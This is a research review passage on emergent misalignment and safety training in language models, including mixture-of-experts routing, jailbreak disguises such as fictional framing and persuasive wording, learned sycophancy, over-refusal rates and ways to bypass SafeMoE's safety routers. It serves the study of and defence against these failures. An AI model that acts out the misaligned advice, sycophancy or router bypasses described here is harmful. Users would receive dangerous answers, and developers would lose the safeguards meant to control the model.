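*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether the spread needs particular shared parameters. The researchers estimated how much each parameter contributed to bad advice by multiplying its value by its gradient. They set the highest-scoring parameters to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks, before fine-tuning the model on bad advice.

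The model still learned to give the bad advice but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. In most cases, removing parameters chosen using one kind of bad advice also reduced the spread of misalignment from another kind, while removing random parameters did not. This supports a version of the claim that sharing is necessary, because the transfer weakened even though the training succeeded. It also shows that which parameters are shared matters more than how many, since every input still used nearly all the other parameters.

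Nadaf intervened on representations instead. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as cautious. Before any harmful training, he extracted a small set of directions from the differences between the two readings. Removing these directions from the model's representations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

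Preventing the weights from changing along the same directions had no effect, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. The two experiments trained different sets of adapters, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, the effects also spread when gradient masks confined the updates.

### Why only some models show the effect

In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein reported that training on insecure code did not misalign most of the models they tested, which is evidence against the idea that the shared machinery is so easy to move. They trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had them complete 240 neutral sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code in both runs, and three others were worse in one run. In the affected runs, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before the misalignment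 appeared.

Bad medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all 12 models, and the misalignment appeared at about 39% progress. Li and colleagues found that the insecure code lies much farther from general questions than the advice datasets do, which may explain the difference. At that distance, a step on code changes the answers to general questions much less than a step on medical advice does, and it may take many repetitions to have a visible effect. Haseeb and Tahir's finding of shared heads is also consistent with the effect being rare, since they studied only models trained on advice.

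Nadaf's measurement of the first training step also fits. He took the dot product of that step with the gradient of the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. A step on insecure code increased this preference about 7% more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. But relative to its size, a step on harmless chat increased it more than the insecure code did. So code and general questions are connected from the start, but very little of that connection is specific to bad intent.

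Differences in method probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein required a significant gap between insecure and secure training in two runs, which is a stricter test than requiring a nonzero rate of misaligned answers. They also used rank-32 adapters, and Drake and Eberstadt found only half as much spread at that rank as at rank one.

The two models with a consistent effect were among the largest, and both are mixture-of-experts models, so dividing the parameters among experts did not stop the change from spreading in these two cases. But the adapters also modified the shared attention mechanism, so the experiment cannot show whether the change spread through the experts or through the attention mechanism.

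Domingues and colleagues trained eight models with up to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's layers mix information between tokens with a mechanism other than standard attention. The adapters did not modify this mechanism, which the researchers suggest could explain the low score. But the adapters did modify the feedforward part of all 64 layers, which every token passes through, so a lack of shared parameters cannot be the reason. Gemma-4-31B also changed little, at 0.079, which suggests that the newest models may be less affected for other reasons.

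### Keeping narrow training narrow

Researchers have also tried to teach the narrow task without letting the behaviour spread, a goal known as selective generalization. Experiments in 2025 compared seven methods for making Qwen3-8B give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. The researchers limited themselves to about 300 examples of good behaviour.

With these examples mixed into the training data, the model learned to handle them but still misbehaved elsewhere. Giving them enough weight to prevent this made the model worse at the task. Penalizing changes to the original model's next-token probabilities on the good examples worked best, but every method involved some trade-off between learning the task and preserving alignment.

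One of the seven methods applied the dot-product formula directly, by removing the part of each training step that lay along the gradient of the good examples. To a first approximation, the step then leaves the loss on those examples unchanged. The method does not protect the model's behaviour on an unseen request whose gradient points in another direction, a gap that alignment training shares.

A related experiment used no harmful data. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, so the model always agreed. The model became better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

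Other methods have similar limits:

- **Stopping early:** Schreiber and Goldstein avoided the misalignment from insecure code in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. With medical advice, they never managed this.
- **Changing the prompts:** In a method called inoculation, the training prompts make the bad behaviour expected. It reduced Drake and Eberstadt's rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that the right prompts can bring the behaviour back.
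- **Removing directions:** Nadaf's intervention also eliminated the bad advice that the training was supposed to teach. He measured both outcomes with the same alignment score, so he could not tell whether the model had lost the narrow skill or just become better behaved overall.
- **Steering away:** Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

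Orgad and colleagues had the most success at separating the two, which suggests that the trade-off is not always unavoidable.

### Whether good behaviour spreads as easily

The dot-product formula applies equally to good and bad behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, and arbitrarily labelled one of them "misaligned". They trained a small model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then trained it to give the misaligned answer for a single combination of topic and task. The misaligned answer spread to other combinations, especially those with a similar task. Because the labels are arbitrary, an aligned answer should be able to spread in the same way.

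Their experiments with real language support this. They misaligned models with data from one of 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical tutoring or financial summaries, then trained them on good answers from one combination. Good answers from almost any of the 12 brought broad misalignment close to zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Training on beneficial traits in health conversations also improved behaviour in other domains.

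However, the misaligned models had all been through alignment training before the researchers corrupted them. The good examples may have restored behaviour the models had already learned for many situations, as may have happened when English refusals restored refusal in other languages. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when they matched the lengths.

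A model that gives harmful answers to 6% of unrelated questions is alarming, but alignment training that improved behaviour in only 6% of unseen situations would be a failure. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that a change to shared parameters can affect behaviour far outside the training task, but not that it does so reliably enough for alignment training.

Good behaviour is also often more selective than misalignment. Adding the same vector everywhere can make a model reckless on many subjects, and any harmful answer that results counts as misalignment. But adding a vector that promotes refusal everywhere would also make the model refuse harmless requests, so a constant vector is not enough to produce good behaviour. In the arithmetic experiment, the model kept agreeing with wrong answers about divisors after training on examples of correcting users about capital cities, and stopped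 only when the examples were about divisors.

A fair comparison would start with a model without alignment training that behaves well about half the time, so that it has equal room to improve and to get worse. Researchers could train one copy on good answers and another on bad answers to the same questions, then compare how much each copy's behaviour changed on subjects left out of the training.

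## Interventions in mixture-of-experts models

The insecure-code experiments did not show whether misalignment spread through a mixture-of-experts model's experts or its attention mechanism. Other experiments on such models can separate the effects of these parts, because researchers can record which experts the router selects, make it select others, or train the experts and routers at different times.

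### How often two inputs use the same experts

All tokens share the attention mechanism and the routers, so they differ mainly in which routed experts they use. If a layer's router picks k of its E experts at random for each token, a training step on one token updates, on average, k/E of the experts that another token uses. That is 25% for Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, and 6.25% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

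In the Indian-language model, two tokens with no routed experts in common still shared about 58% of their active parameters. *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) gives total and active parameter counts for three other models, enough to make similar estimates.

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Expected overlap in experts | Share of active parameters outside the routed experts |
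|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | About 38% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | About 50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | About 45% |

The last column slightly overstates sharing because it counts the whole table that converts tokens into vectors, even though the model uses only one row of it for each token.

A whole training example reaches far more experts than a single token does, as in the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V4. In a Qwen3 layer, the chance that a 100-token example misses a particular expert is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%, so the example would reach about 99.8% of them. Ordinary training on a few long examples would therefore update nearly every expert, at least slightly.

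These figures assume that the router is equally likely to pick any expert and chooses independently for each token, but real routers do neither. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and compared the experts each area used most. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged about 0.87 in each of three models, whereas random sets would score about 0.03 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one middle layer of that model, five of the 128 experts received 67% of the routing weight. By default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. That token may look much the same in every subject, so the overlap across whole texts is probably lower.

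Tokens in the same text also tend to use the same experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found that this tendency was generally stronger in other languages than in English, and strongest in low-resource languages. A Swahili example would therefore probably use fewer experts than an English one of the same length.

### Sharing an expert without sharing its neurons

Two tokens can use the same expert to very different degrees. Each expert is a small feedforward network, and the layer multiplies its output by a routing weight p. For the expert's outgoing weights, the dot product between two tokens' gradients works out as

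pᵢpⱼ × (aᵢ · aⱼ) × (δᵢ · δⱼ)

Here a lists the activations of the expert's neurons, and δ describes how the loss depends on the layer's output, as in the earlier formula for a single layer. If the expert's routing weight is 0.4 for both tokens, the first factor is 0.16. If the weight is 0.05 for one of them, the factor is 0.02, an eighth as large. The product is zero if the tokens activate no neurons in common within the expert.

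*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the important neurons differ between kinds of text. The researchers scored each neuron by its activation, its expert's routing weight and the size of its outgoing weights, then selected the top 6.25% in each layer of six models. Two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15% to 24%. Much of the agreement within a domain was on specific neurons, since the overlap would have been 22 to 40 percentage points lower if the samples had agreed only on how many important neurons each expert held.

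Neuron overlap also depended on format. Averaged over several selection sizes, multiple-choice and free-response texts on the same subject shared about 35% of their important neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for samples in the same format. Counting shared experts may therefore overstate how strongly training in one format can affect another.

Zhou and colleagues also followed the neuron scores through training. Supervised fine-tuning changed the ranking somewhat: the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in a second model, Instella. Later stages, including preference training, barely changed it, with correlations above 0.99. Preference training therefore seems to leave the existing division of labour mostly intact. But the researchers scored the neurons on ordinary text, and a neuron can keep its rank while its effect on the output changes, so the finding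 doesn't rule out important changes in how the models refuse requests.

### When routers separate similar questions

Routers can also send inputs that need the same skill to different experts. Li and colleagues used a separate embedding model to group science questions by meaning. The questions' embeddings formed clear clusters, but a pretrained model's routing weights for the same questions did not, and similar questions often went to different experts.

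The researchers then retrained only the routers in the last five layers, about 0.0095% of the model's parameters. For each training question i, they minimized

usual loss + λ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

where rᵢ lists the routing weights for question i. The sum covers similar questions that the model already answered correctly, Wᵢⱼ is larger for closer neighbours, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Training thus pulled each question towards the experts that had worked for questions like it.

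DeepSeekMoE's score on the MMLU exam rose from 46.2% to 56.8%, compared with 49.3% when the researchers tuned the routers directly without the extra term. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, it rose from 62.2% to 67.4%, although the training data contained no maths. The experts had not changed, so training can transfer to a new subject just by redirecting inputs among them. This isn't evidence of transfer without shared parameters, since every token uses the routers.

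### Training experts and routers in turn

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary safety fine-tuning can steer harmful requests away from the experts that lead to harmful answers without correcting those experts. A different input might then still reach them and get a harmful answer.

They studied harmful requests disguised in three ways: altered text, fictional framing and persuasive wording. Their method, RASA, starts with pairs of requests that have the same harmful purpose. The model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one. The researchers check the pairs again in each round of training and discard any that no longer meet this condition. Each round has two phases:

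1. **Experts:** The software measures how often each expert is active on the disguised requests and subtracts how often it is active on the plain ones. An expert active for 30% of disguised requests and 10% of plain ones scores 0.2. The researchers train the highest-scoring experts to refuse the disguised requests and freeze the other experts and the routers.
2. **Routers:** The researchers freeze all the experts and train the routers to treat disguised requests more like plain ones. The loss measures how far the average routing weights for the disguised requests are from those for the plain requests, which serve as a fixed target.

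The router phase is meant to keep disguised requests from reaching experts that the earlier expert phase missed. The expert phase can also cause harmless requests to drift towards the experts that have learned to refuse, and the router phase counters this.

### Restoring the original routing

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used as it read each disguised request. They then forced the fine-tuned models to use the same experts while reading that request, but let them use their own routing while writing their answers. If fine-tuning had corrected the experts, the models should still have responded safely. The table shows how often each model responded harmlessly to the harmful requests.

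| Disguise | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, original routing restored | RASA | RASA, original routing restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Fictional framing | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasive wording | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

When the original routing was restored, the ordinarily fine-tuned model lost 38 to 46 percentage points, while the RASA model lost only 4 to 6. The reported drop for ordinary fine-tuning was also about 40 points in Mixtral, which has far fewer and larger experts. The refusals that ordinary fine-tuning produced therefore depended heavily on changes in routing.

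The improvements did not depend on routing alone. With its original routing restored, the model kept 27% of its improvement on altered text, 49% on fictional framing and 41% on persuasive wording. Ordinary fine-tuning must have changed something else that helped, such as the experts or the attention mechanism.

The comparison also favours RASA, because restoring the original routing changed the RASA model's routing less than it changed the ordinarily fine-tuned model's. By the researchers' measure, ordinary fine-tuning had shifted the distribution of routing weights five to nine times as far from the original as RASA had. A fairer test would disturb both models' routing by the same amount.

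The drop after ordinary fine-tuning may not mean that the model had been routing tokens away from harmful experts. Its experts and routers had trained together, so mismatching them could disrupt refusals even if the original experts were no longer harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused only a 15% to 18% reduction in the use of the experts that Liang and colleagues consider critical to safety. This reduction could matter if it affected a few important tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

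Another problem is that ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged the model. In the paper's separate comparison of training methods, OLMoE refused between 72% and 100% of harmless requests after it, depending on the disguise in the training data. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to between 1% and 37%. If the models in the restoration test were similarly damaged, their near-perfect safety came partly from refusing almost everything, and the test may be weak evidence about carefully balanced safety training.

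Research on unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular knowledge from a model, offers independent support for the shortcut. *GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning can change the routers so that questions no longer reach the experts with the relevant knowledge, which remains in the model. *SEUF* (2024) found that questions moved away from those experts even when the routers' parameters were frozen. This happened because training changed the outputs of earlier layers, which later routers take as input.

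### Were the selected experts responsible?

Liang and colleagues tested whether the experts that RASA had trained were necessary for its effect. When they reset these experts to their original values and left the rest of the trained model unchanged, the share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. Resetting an equal number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 92%.

The drop to 31% shows that the changes to these experts mattered, but the random control is weak. RASA changed only the selected experts, so most of the randomly chosen ones would already have had their original values, and restoring them would have had no effect. The control therefore cannot show that RASA chose better experts to train than random selection would have.

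In a more informative test, the researchers measured how much the expert changes achieve on their own. They copied only the trained experts into the original model, which raised its share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%. That gain is about 70% of the full improvement. By contrast, a version of OLMoE with only its routers trained on fictional framing responded harmlessly just 8% of the time. Routing disguised requests more like plain ones was evidently not enough to make the model refuse them.

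The location of the important experts is less clear. For OLMoE, Liang and colleagues report that 86% to 96% of the experts selected during training were in the first four of 16 layers. But elsewhere they describe selecting 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, which would have spread them evenly across layers. When they averaged the scores over all the training batches before ranking the experts, the top experts were spread across the model.

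### Narrow transfer or widespread refusal

Training OLMoE with RASA made it resist the disguise in its training data, but often not other disguises. The table shows the share of harmless responses to harmful requests in each disguise, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look harmful.

| Disguise used in training | Altered text | Fictional framing | Persuasive wording | Over-refusal |
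|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| Altered text | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| Fictional framing | 38% | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| Persuasive wording | 39% | 58% | 100% | 24% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |

Only one of the six tests on an untrained disguise shows a large improvement, with training on persuasive wording raising the score on fictional framing from 10% to 58%. In another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same training raised that score only from 4% to 6%.

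The training generalized much better to new subjects than to new disguises. Liang and colleagues tested OLMoE on StrongREJECT, a separate set of harmful requests. After training on one disguise, the model responded harmlessly to 96% to 100% of the new requests in that disguise, compared with 20% to 25% before training. For new requests in other disguises, the rates were 18% to 55%.

Part of the explanation may be that different disguises use different experts. The experts RASA selected for any two disguises had Jaccard similarities of 0.31 to 0.38, well above the 0.07 expected by chance but far from complete overlap. Liang and colleagues suggest that the shared experts allow some transfer and that the experts specific to each disguise limit it. But the overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why, in OLMoE, training on persuasive wording helped with fictional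 framing while training on fictional framing made results on persuasive wording slightly worse.

Liang and colleagues also repeated the training with randomly selected experts and with all the model's parameters. The next table shows the results for OLMoE after training on altered text. The scores in the last two rows are calculated from RASA's scores and the published differences from them.

| Parameters trained | Altered text | Fictional framing | Persuasive wording | Over-refusal |
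|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts selected by RASA | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| Randomly selected experts | 100% | 96% | 84% | 34% |
| All parameters | 99% | 100% | 98% | 72% |

Training random experts was enough to teach the model to refuse the disguised requests it trained on, but refusal then spread much more widely than when RASA chose the experts. Both methods trained the same number of experts, so the choice of experts must have made the difference. RASA picks experts that a particular disguise activates more than plain requests do. Harmless requests and requests in other disguises probably activate these experts less, which would limit both transfer and over-refusal.

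This is some of the most direct evidence that alignment training transfers less when unseen inputs use fewer of the changed parameters. However, the researchers did not measure how often requests in the other disguises used the trained experts, so less overlap is a plausible but unproven cause.

Wider refusal was not always an improvement. In the table, random experts gave the best balance on the two unseen disguises, since harmless responses increased much more than over-refusal. After training on fictional framing, however, random experts led OLMoE to refuse 84% of the harmless requests, and the model did well on the other disguises mostly because it refused nearly everything.

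Using RASA to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on all three disguises also raised its over-refusal rate from 5% to 24%, although its scores on general knowledge and maths stayed about the same or improved. RASA transferred only weakly to longer conversations. In a test where another AI system adapted its requests over several turns, the version of OLMoE trained on single requests gave harmless responses 20% of the time, up from zero. Training on such conversations increased this to between 45% and 55%.

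A stress test designed against RASA supports the method more clearly. OLMoE trained with RASA gave harmful answers 12% of the time, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% for the original model. The test covered only one model and one type of attack.

### Languages share experts in the middle layers

The RASA experiments varied the disguise but did not test whether refusals carried over to other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues studied how languages share experts by giving four models the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. For each sentence, they averaged the routing weights over all tokens and compared this average with the one for the English version.

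The models routed different languages to quite different experts in the early and late layers but to much more similar ones in the middle. The pattern was clearest for languages the models knew well. Bambara, which they hardly understood, was routed differently from English throughout. In OLMoE's middle layers, the more a language's routing differed from that of English, the worse the model's reading comprehension in that language tended to be, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.95. In GPT-OSS-20B, the correlations were between −0.40 and −0.60.

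Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether sharing experts helps by changing the routing. They identified the experts that the models used much more often for English maths problems than for general English text. They then raised these experts' router scores in the middle layers while the models solved maths problems in other languages, and did the same for medical questions. The table shows average accuracy in languages other than English.

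| Model | Maths: before | Maths: after | Medicine: before | Medicine: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

Accuracy on the English maths problems fell slightly in all three models, so the intervention did not simply make them better at maths. It seems to have helped them use abilities in other languages that they already used in English. The average gains are small, and the results vary widely. In maths, GPT-OSS-20B gained 9.6 points in Swahili, while Qwen3 lost 4.4 points in Thai. The researchers also tuned the strength of the intervention for each model, which may have made the results look somewhat better. Still, the choice of layer mattered a great deal, since steering even slightly outside the middle layers reduced accuracy.

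*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports similar results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Steering its middle layers towards experts associated with English raised maths accuracy in six other languages by an average of 1.9 points, and steering towards those associated with Chinese raised it by 0.7 points. Accuracy in Swahili rose by 7.2 points with the English experts, but accuracy in Japanese rose only with the Chinese experts, by 0.8 points.

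The study also disabled experts that the model used far more for one language than for others. Disabling the Swahili experts in the early layers cut the model's maths accuracy in Swahili from 54.8% to 6.8%. Disabling the French experts in the late layers left accuracy intact, but the share of answers that stayed in French fell from 88% to 3.6%. Disabling such experts in the middle layers had little effect in most languages. This is consistent with languages sharing those layers, but there were also fewer such experts to disable there.

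Researchers have begun to build this kind of sharing into training. *RA-MoE* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that its routing in one language follows routing that led to correct answers in another. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) adds a routing term to the training loss, but only in layers where languages already share experts, because forcing them to share experts in other layers can do harm.

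### From capability to refusal

The steering experiments measured capability, not safety. Better routing might help a model recognize and refuse a harmful request in Swahili, but it might also help the model give a more competent harmful answer. To test this, researchers could steer both harmful and harmless Swahili requests towards the experts that the model uses when it refuses in English.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) suggests where such an experiment might work. For each language and layer in Sarvam-30B, a model for Indian languages, it identifies the ten experts whose use correlates most strongly with whether a request is harmful. At layer 11, English shares five to seven of its ten experts with each Indian language tested. By layer 18, near the output, it shares at most two, no more than expected by chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B shows the same pattern.

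The shared refusal pathways found in dense models may therefore exist only in part here. English refusal training that mainly changed the late experts might barely improve refusals in Hindi, while changes to the middle experts or to attention could affect both languages. The study presents the split near the output as a possible reason refusal can fail in only one language. Its evidence is correlational, so it does not show that these experts cause refusals. A direct test would be to train only the middle experts in one copy of the model and only the late experts in another, both on English refusals, then compare how much each copy improved in Hindi.

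## Designs that separate safety from the rest of the model

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the developers do not decide which experts learn to refuse. Some newer designs put safe behaviour in one part of the system, so that developers can change that part without retraining everything else. It can help with a request it didn't see in training only if the system routes the request through it.

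| Design | Part that learns the safe behaviour | Inputs that skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adapter, always on | A small network beside the model | None |
| Safety adapter with a classifier | The same network | Those the classifier marks as safe |
| Control tokens | Learned vectors placed before the prompt | Those sent without the vectors |
| SafeMoE | Routers in every layer | None, unless someone bypasses the routers |

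### A safety network beside the model

At Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, left a chat model unchanged and ran a much smaller network beside it. This network reads the model's internal activations and produces its own score for every possible next token. The software then mixes the two sets of scores:

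final scores = λ × (model's scores) + (1 − λ) × (adapter's scores)

At λ = 1 the adapter has no effect, and at λ = 0 only the adapter's scores count. Developers can change λ after training. They can also add a classifier that reads the same activations and switches the adapter on only for requests it flags as unsafe.

The researchers started with Zephyr-7B, a dense model without explicit safety training, and used preference training on examples of helpful and harmless answers. They built one adapter as a small side network and another by copying the model's last two layers and fine-tuning the copies. They measured compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT and general ability on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following.

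| Method | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning through an adapter inside the model | 93% | 90% |
| Side network, all requests (λ = 0.4) | 45% | 91% |
| Copied layers, all requests (λ = 0) | 86% | 92% |
| Side network, flagged requests only (λ = 0) | 93% | 98% |
| Copied layers, flagged requests only (λ = 0) | 83% | No discernible loss |

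If the classifier misses a harmful request, the user gets an answer from a model with no safety training. That seems to have been rare here, because the copied layers did just 3 points worse when they handled only the flagged requests. The classifier had been trained on a different dataset, so it generalized to new requests of a familiar kind. But the test did not hold out a language, task or format.

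The 93% reduction for the side network is less convincing. At λ = 0 this network writes poorly, and StrongREJECT gives a low score to any unhelpful answer, so poor writing may account for some of the drop.

A separate safety network still depends on what the main model has learned. Krishna and colleagues trained two classifiers of 25 million parameters to detect false claims in summaries. The classifier that could read a 7-billion-parameter model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the one that couldn't. If the main model represents harmful requests in Swahili poorly, a safety network that reads its activations will probably handle them poorly too.

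### Learned tokens that switch on a rule

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores each safety rule in a few learned vectors, called control tokens. These go before the user's request, and the model processes them like words, although they correspond to no text. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

The rules covered five subjects that a developer might want to block for children: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. For a request on a blocked subject, training raised the probability of a standard refusal. For other requests, it penalized any difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the control tokens. The researchers also trained on combinations of rules, because vectors trained separately worked badly together.

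These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with over-refusal measured on requests outside the blocked subjects:

| Method | One rule: refused | One rule: over-refusal | Four rules: refused | Four rules: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuning through an adapter | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| Five control tokens per rule | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100% | 1.8% |

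Five control tokens hold about 20,500 parameters, compared with 33.6 million in the adapter. Like the 13-parameter adapter, they can affect every input despite their small size, because every token in the request can attend to them. Requests sent without the control tokens get the original model's answer.

The test requests covered the same subjects as the training requests, so the experiment does not show whether the rules transfer. The training also discouraged refusals on other subjects. That suits a rule about alcohol, but a developer who wants a model to avoid harm in general needs the behaviour to spread to subjects the training left out. Researchers could test transfer by training the betting tokens in English and then using them with betting requests written in Swahili.

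### Harmful experts and a safe router

SafeMoE, which Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, introduced, reverses the usual arrangement by training the experts on harmful answers. The aim is to keep the detailed knowledge in those answers while preventing the model from using it to cause harm. Training has two stages:

1. **Experts:** The researchers train a separate adapter on harmful answers in each category, such as cybercrime or animal abuse, and then freeze it.
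2. **Routers:** They add a router to every layer and train only the routers, using 800 safe and informative answers from GPT-4. For each token, the router picks two adapters and sets how much each contributes.

The router examples covered four categories of harm. The researchers tested the model on those four and on 15 others, which makes this the clearest held-out test among the three designs. The averages below come from their results for each category, with Mistral-7B as the base model. They counted an answer as safe if another language model judged it safe.

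| Model | Safe answers, four trained categories | Safe answers, 15 other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 16.1% | 17.7% |
| SafeMoE, 4 experts | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| SafeMoE, 18 experts | 90.4% | 91.0% |

The version with four experts was trained on no examples, harmful or safe, from the other 15 categories, yet it was at least as safe there. The version with 18 experts also gave safe answers to 82.5% of requests in HarmBench, a separate benchmark. It refused only 1.9% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% for the original model, but it scored somewhat lower on general knowledge and maths tests.

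This transfer still involved shared parameters, because every token in every category passes through the trained routers. Without the routers, the experts averaged 2.8% on safety, far below the original model. Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge comes from the experts and its safety from the router.

Their other experiments complicate that conclusion. They gave the router different adapters to choose from but kept its training data the same, then tested the four trained categories. They also rated how informative the safe answers were, from 1 to 10.

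| Adapters available to the router | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on harmful answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Trained only to refuse | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Random and untrained | 80.5% | 1.1 |
| Trained on medicine, finance, cybersecurity and mental health | 15.7% | 2.0 |

With the last set of adapters, the model was no safer than the original model, so the router's training produces safety only with some sets of experts. With random adapters, the answers were mostly safe but almost useless.

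The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also less favourable to SafeMoE than it looks. Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the same 800 answers responded safely only 16% of the time, with an informativeness of 1.7. Lu and colleagues had far better results with 1,000 refusals, but they also trained on many ordinary instructions, so the weak result here may reflect a poor training mix. An adapter trained on the harmful and safe answers together did even worse, at 9.5%, because the harmful answers vastly outnumbered the safe ones. A closer comparison would be a single adapter trained on the harmful answers first and then the safe ones, in the same order as SafeMoE.

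Training only the routers did not work in Liang and colleagues' experiments. But those routers learned to treat disguised requests like plain ones, while SafeMoE's routers were trained directly on producing safe answers.

SafeMoE's design has the same weakness that Liang and colleagues exposed by restoring a model's original routing. The harmful knowledge remains in the experts, and anyone with access to the weights could bypass the routers. When the researchers used the prompt's last token to choose one expert for the whole answer, the model gave unsafe answers again. They have not released the expert weights.

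### Knowledge that developers can switch off

A developer can also isolate dangerous knowledge and remove it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* with a method called GRAM. GRAM builds on gradient routing, which controls which parameters each training example can change. AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small module to every feedforward layer for each sensitive subject. The main experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialized code, the programming language Lisp. Labels on the data determine which modules take part:

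- **Virology text** runs through the main model and the virology module. Training always updates that module but updates the main model only about half the time.
- **General text** always updates the main model. On about a fifth of the batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part, so that the main model learns to work with or without it.

After training, developers can delete the virology module or leave it on for trusted users. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run.

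The researchers compared GRAM with data filtering, in which a model never trains on the sensitive text. They scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. A model that scores 1 predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and one that scores 0.5 predicts it as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

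In a small model trained on children's stories, topics averaged 0.95 when their modules were on, compared with 0.96 for filtered models that had trained on those topics. The topic of deadlines scored 0.61 with its module off, compared with 0.65 for filtering. The model could still predict stories about deadlines fairly well because its main part had learned about stories in general. Removing a module therefore does not remove abilities the model gains from related data.

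The results were similar in an 800-million-parameter model trained on the four sensitive subjects. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while a model treated with unlearning recovered the knowledge almost completely. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained knowledge widened with model size.

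All these results measure text prediction, not performance on actual tasks. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Roland and colleagues do not resolve how to train such a model to follow instructions, so the study does not show how alignment training would work in one.

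### Why removal needs less generalization

*Position* (2026) argues for treating capability control and alignment as separate goals. It describes capability control as setting hard limits that hold even when someone tries to get around them. Alignment often depends on context and preferences, so the two goals place different demands on generalization.

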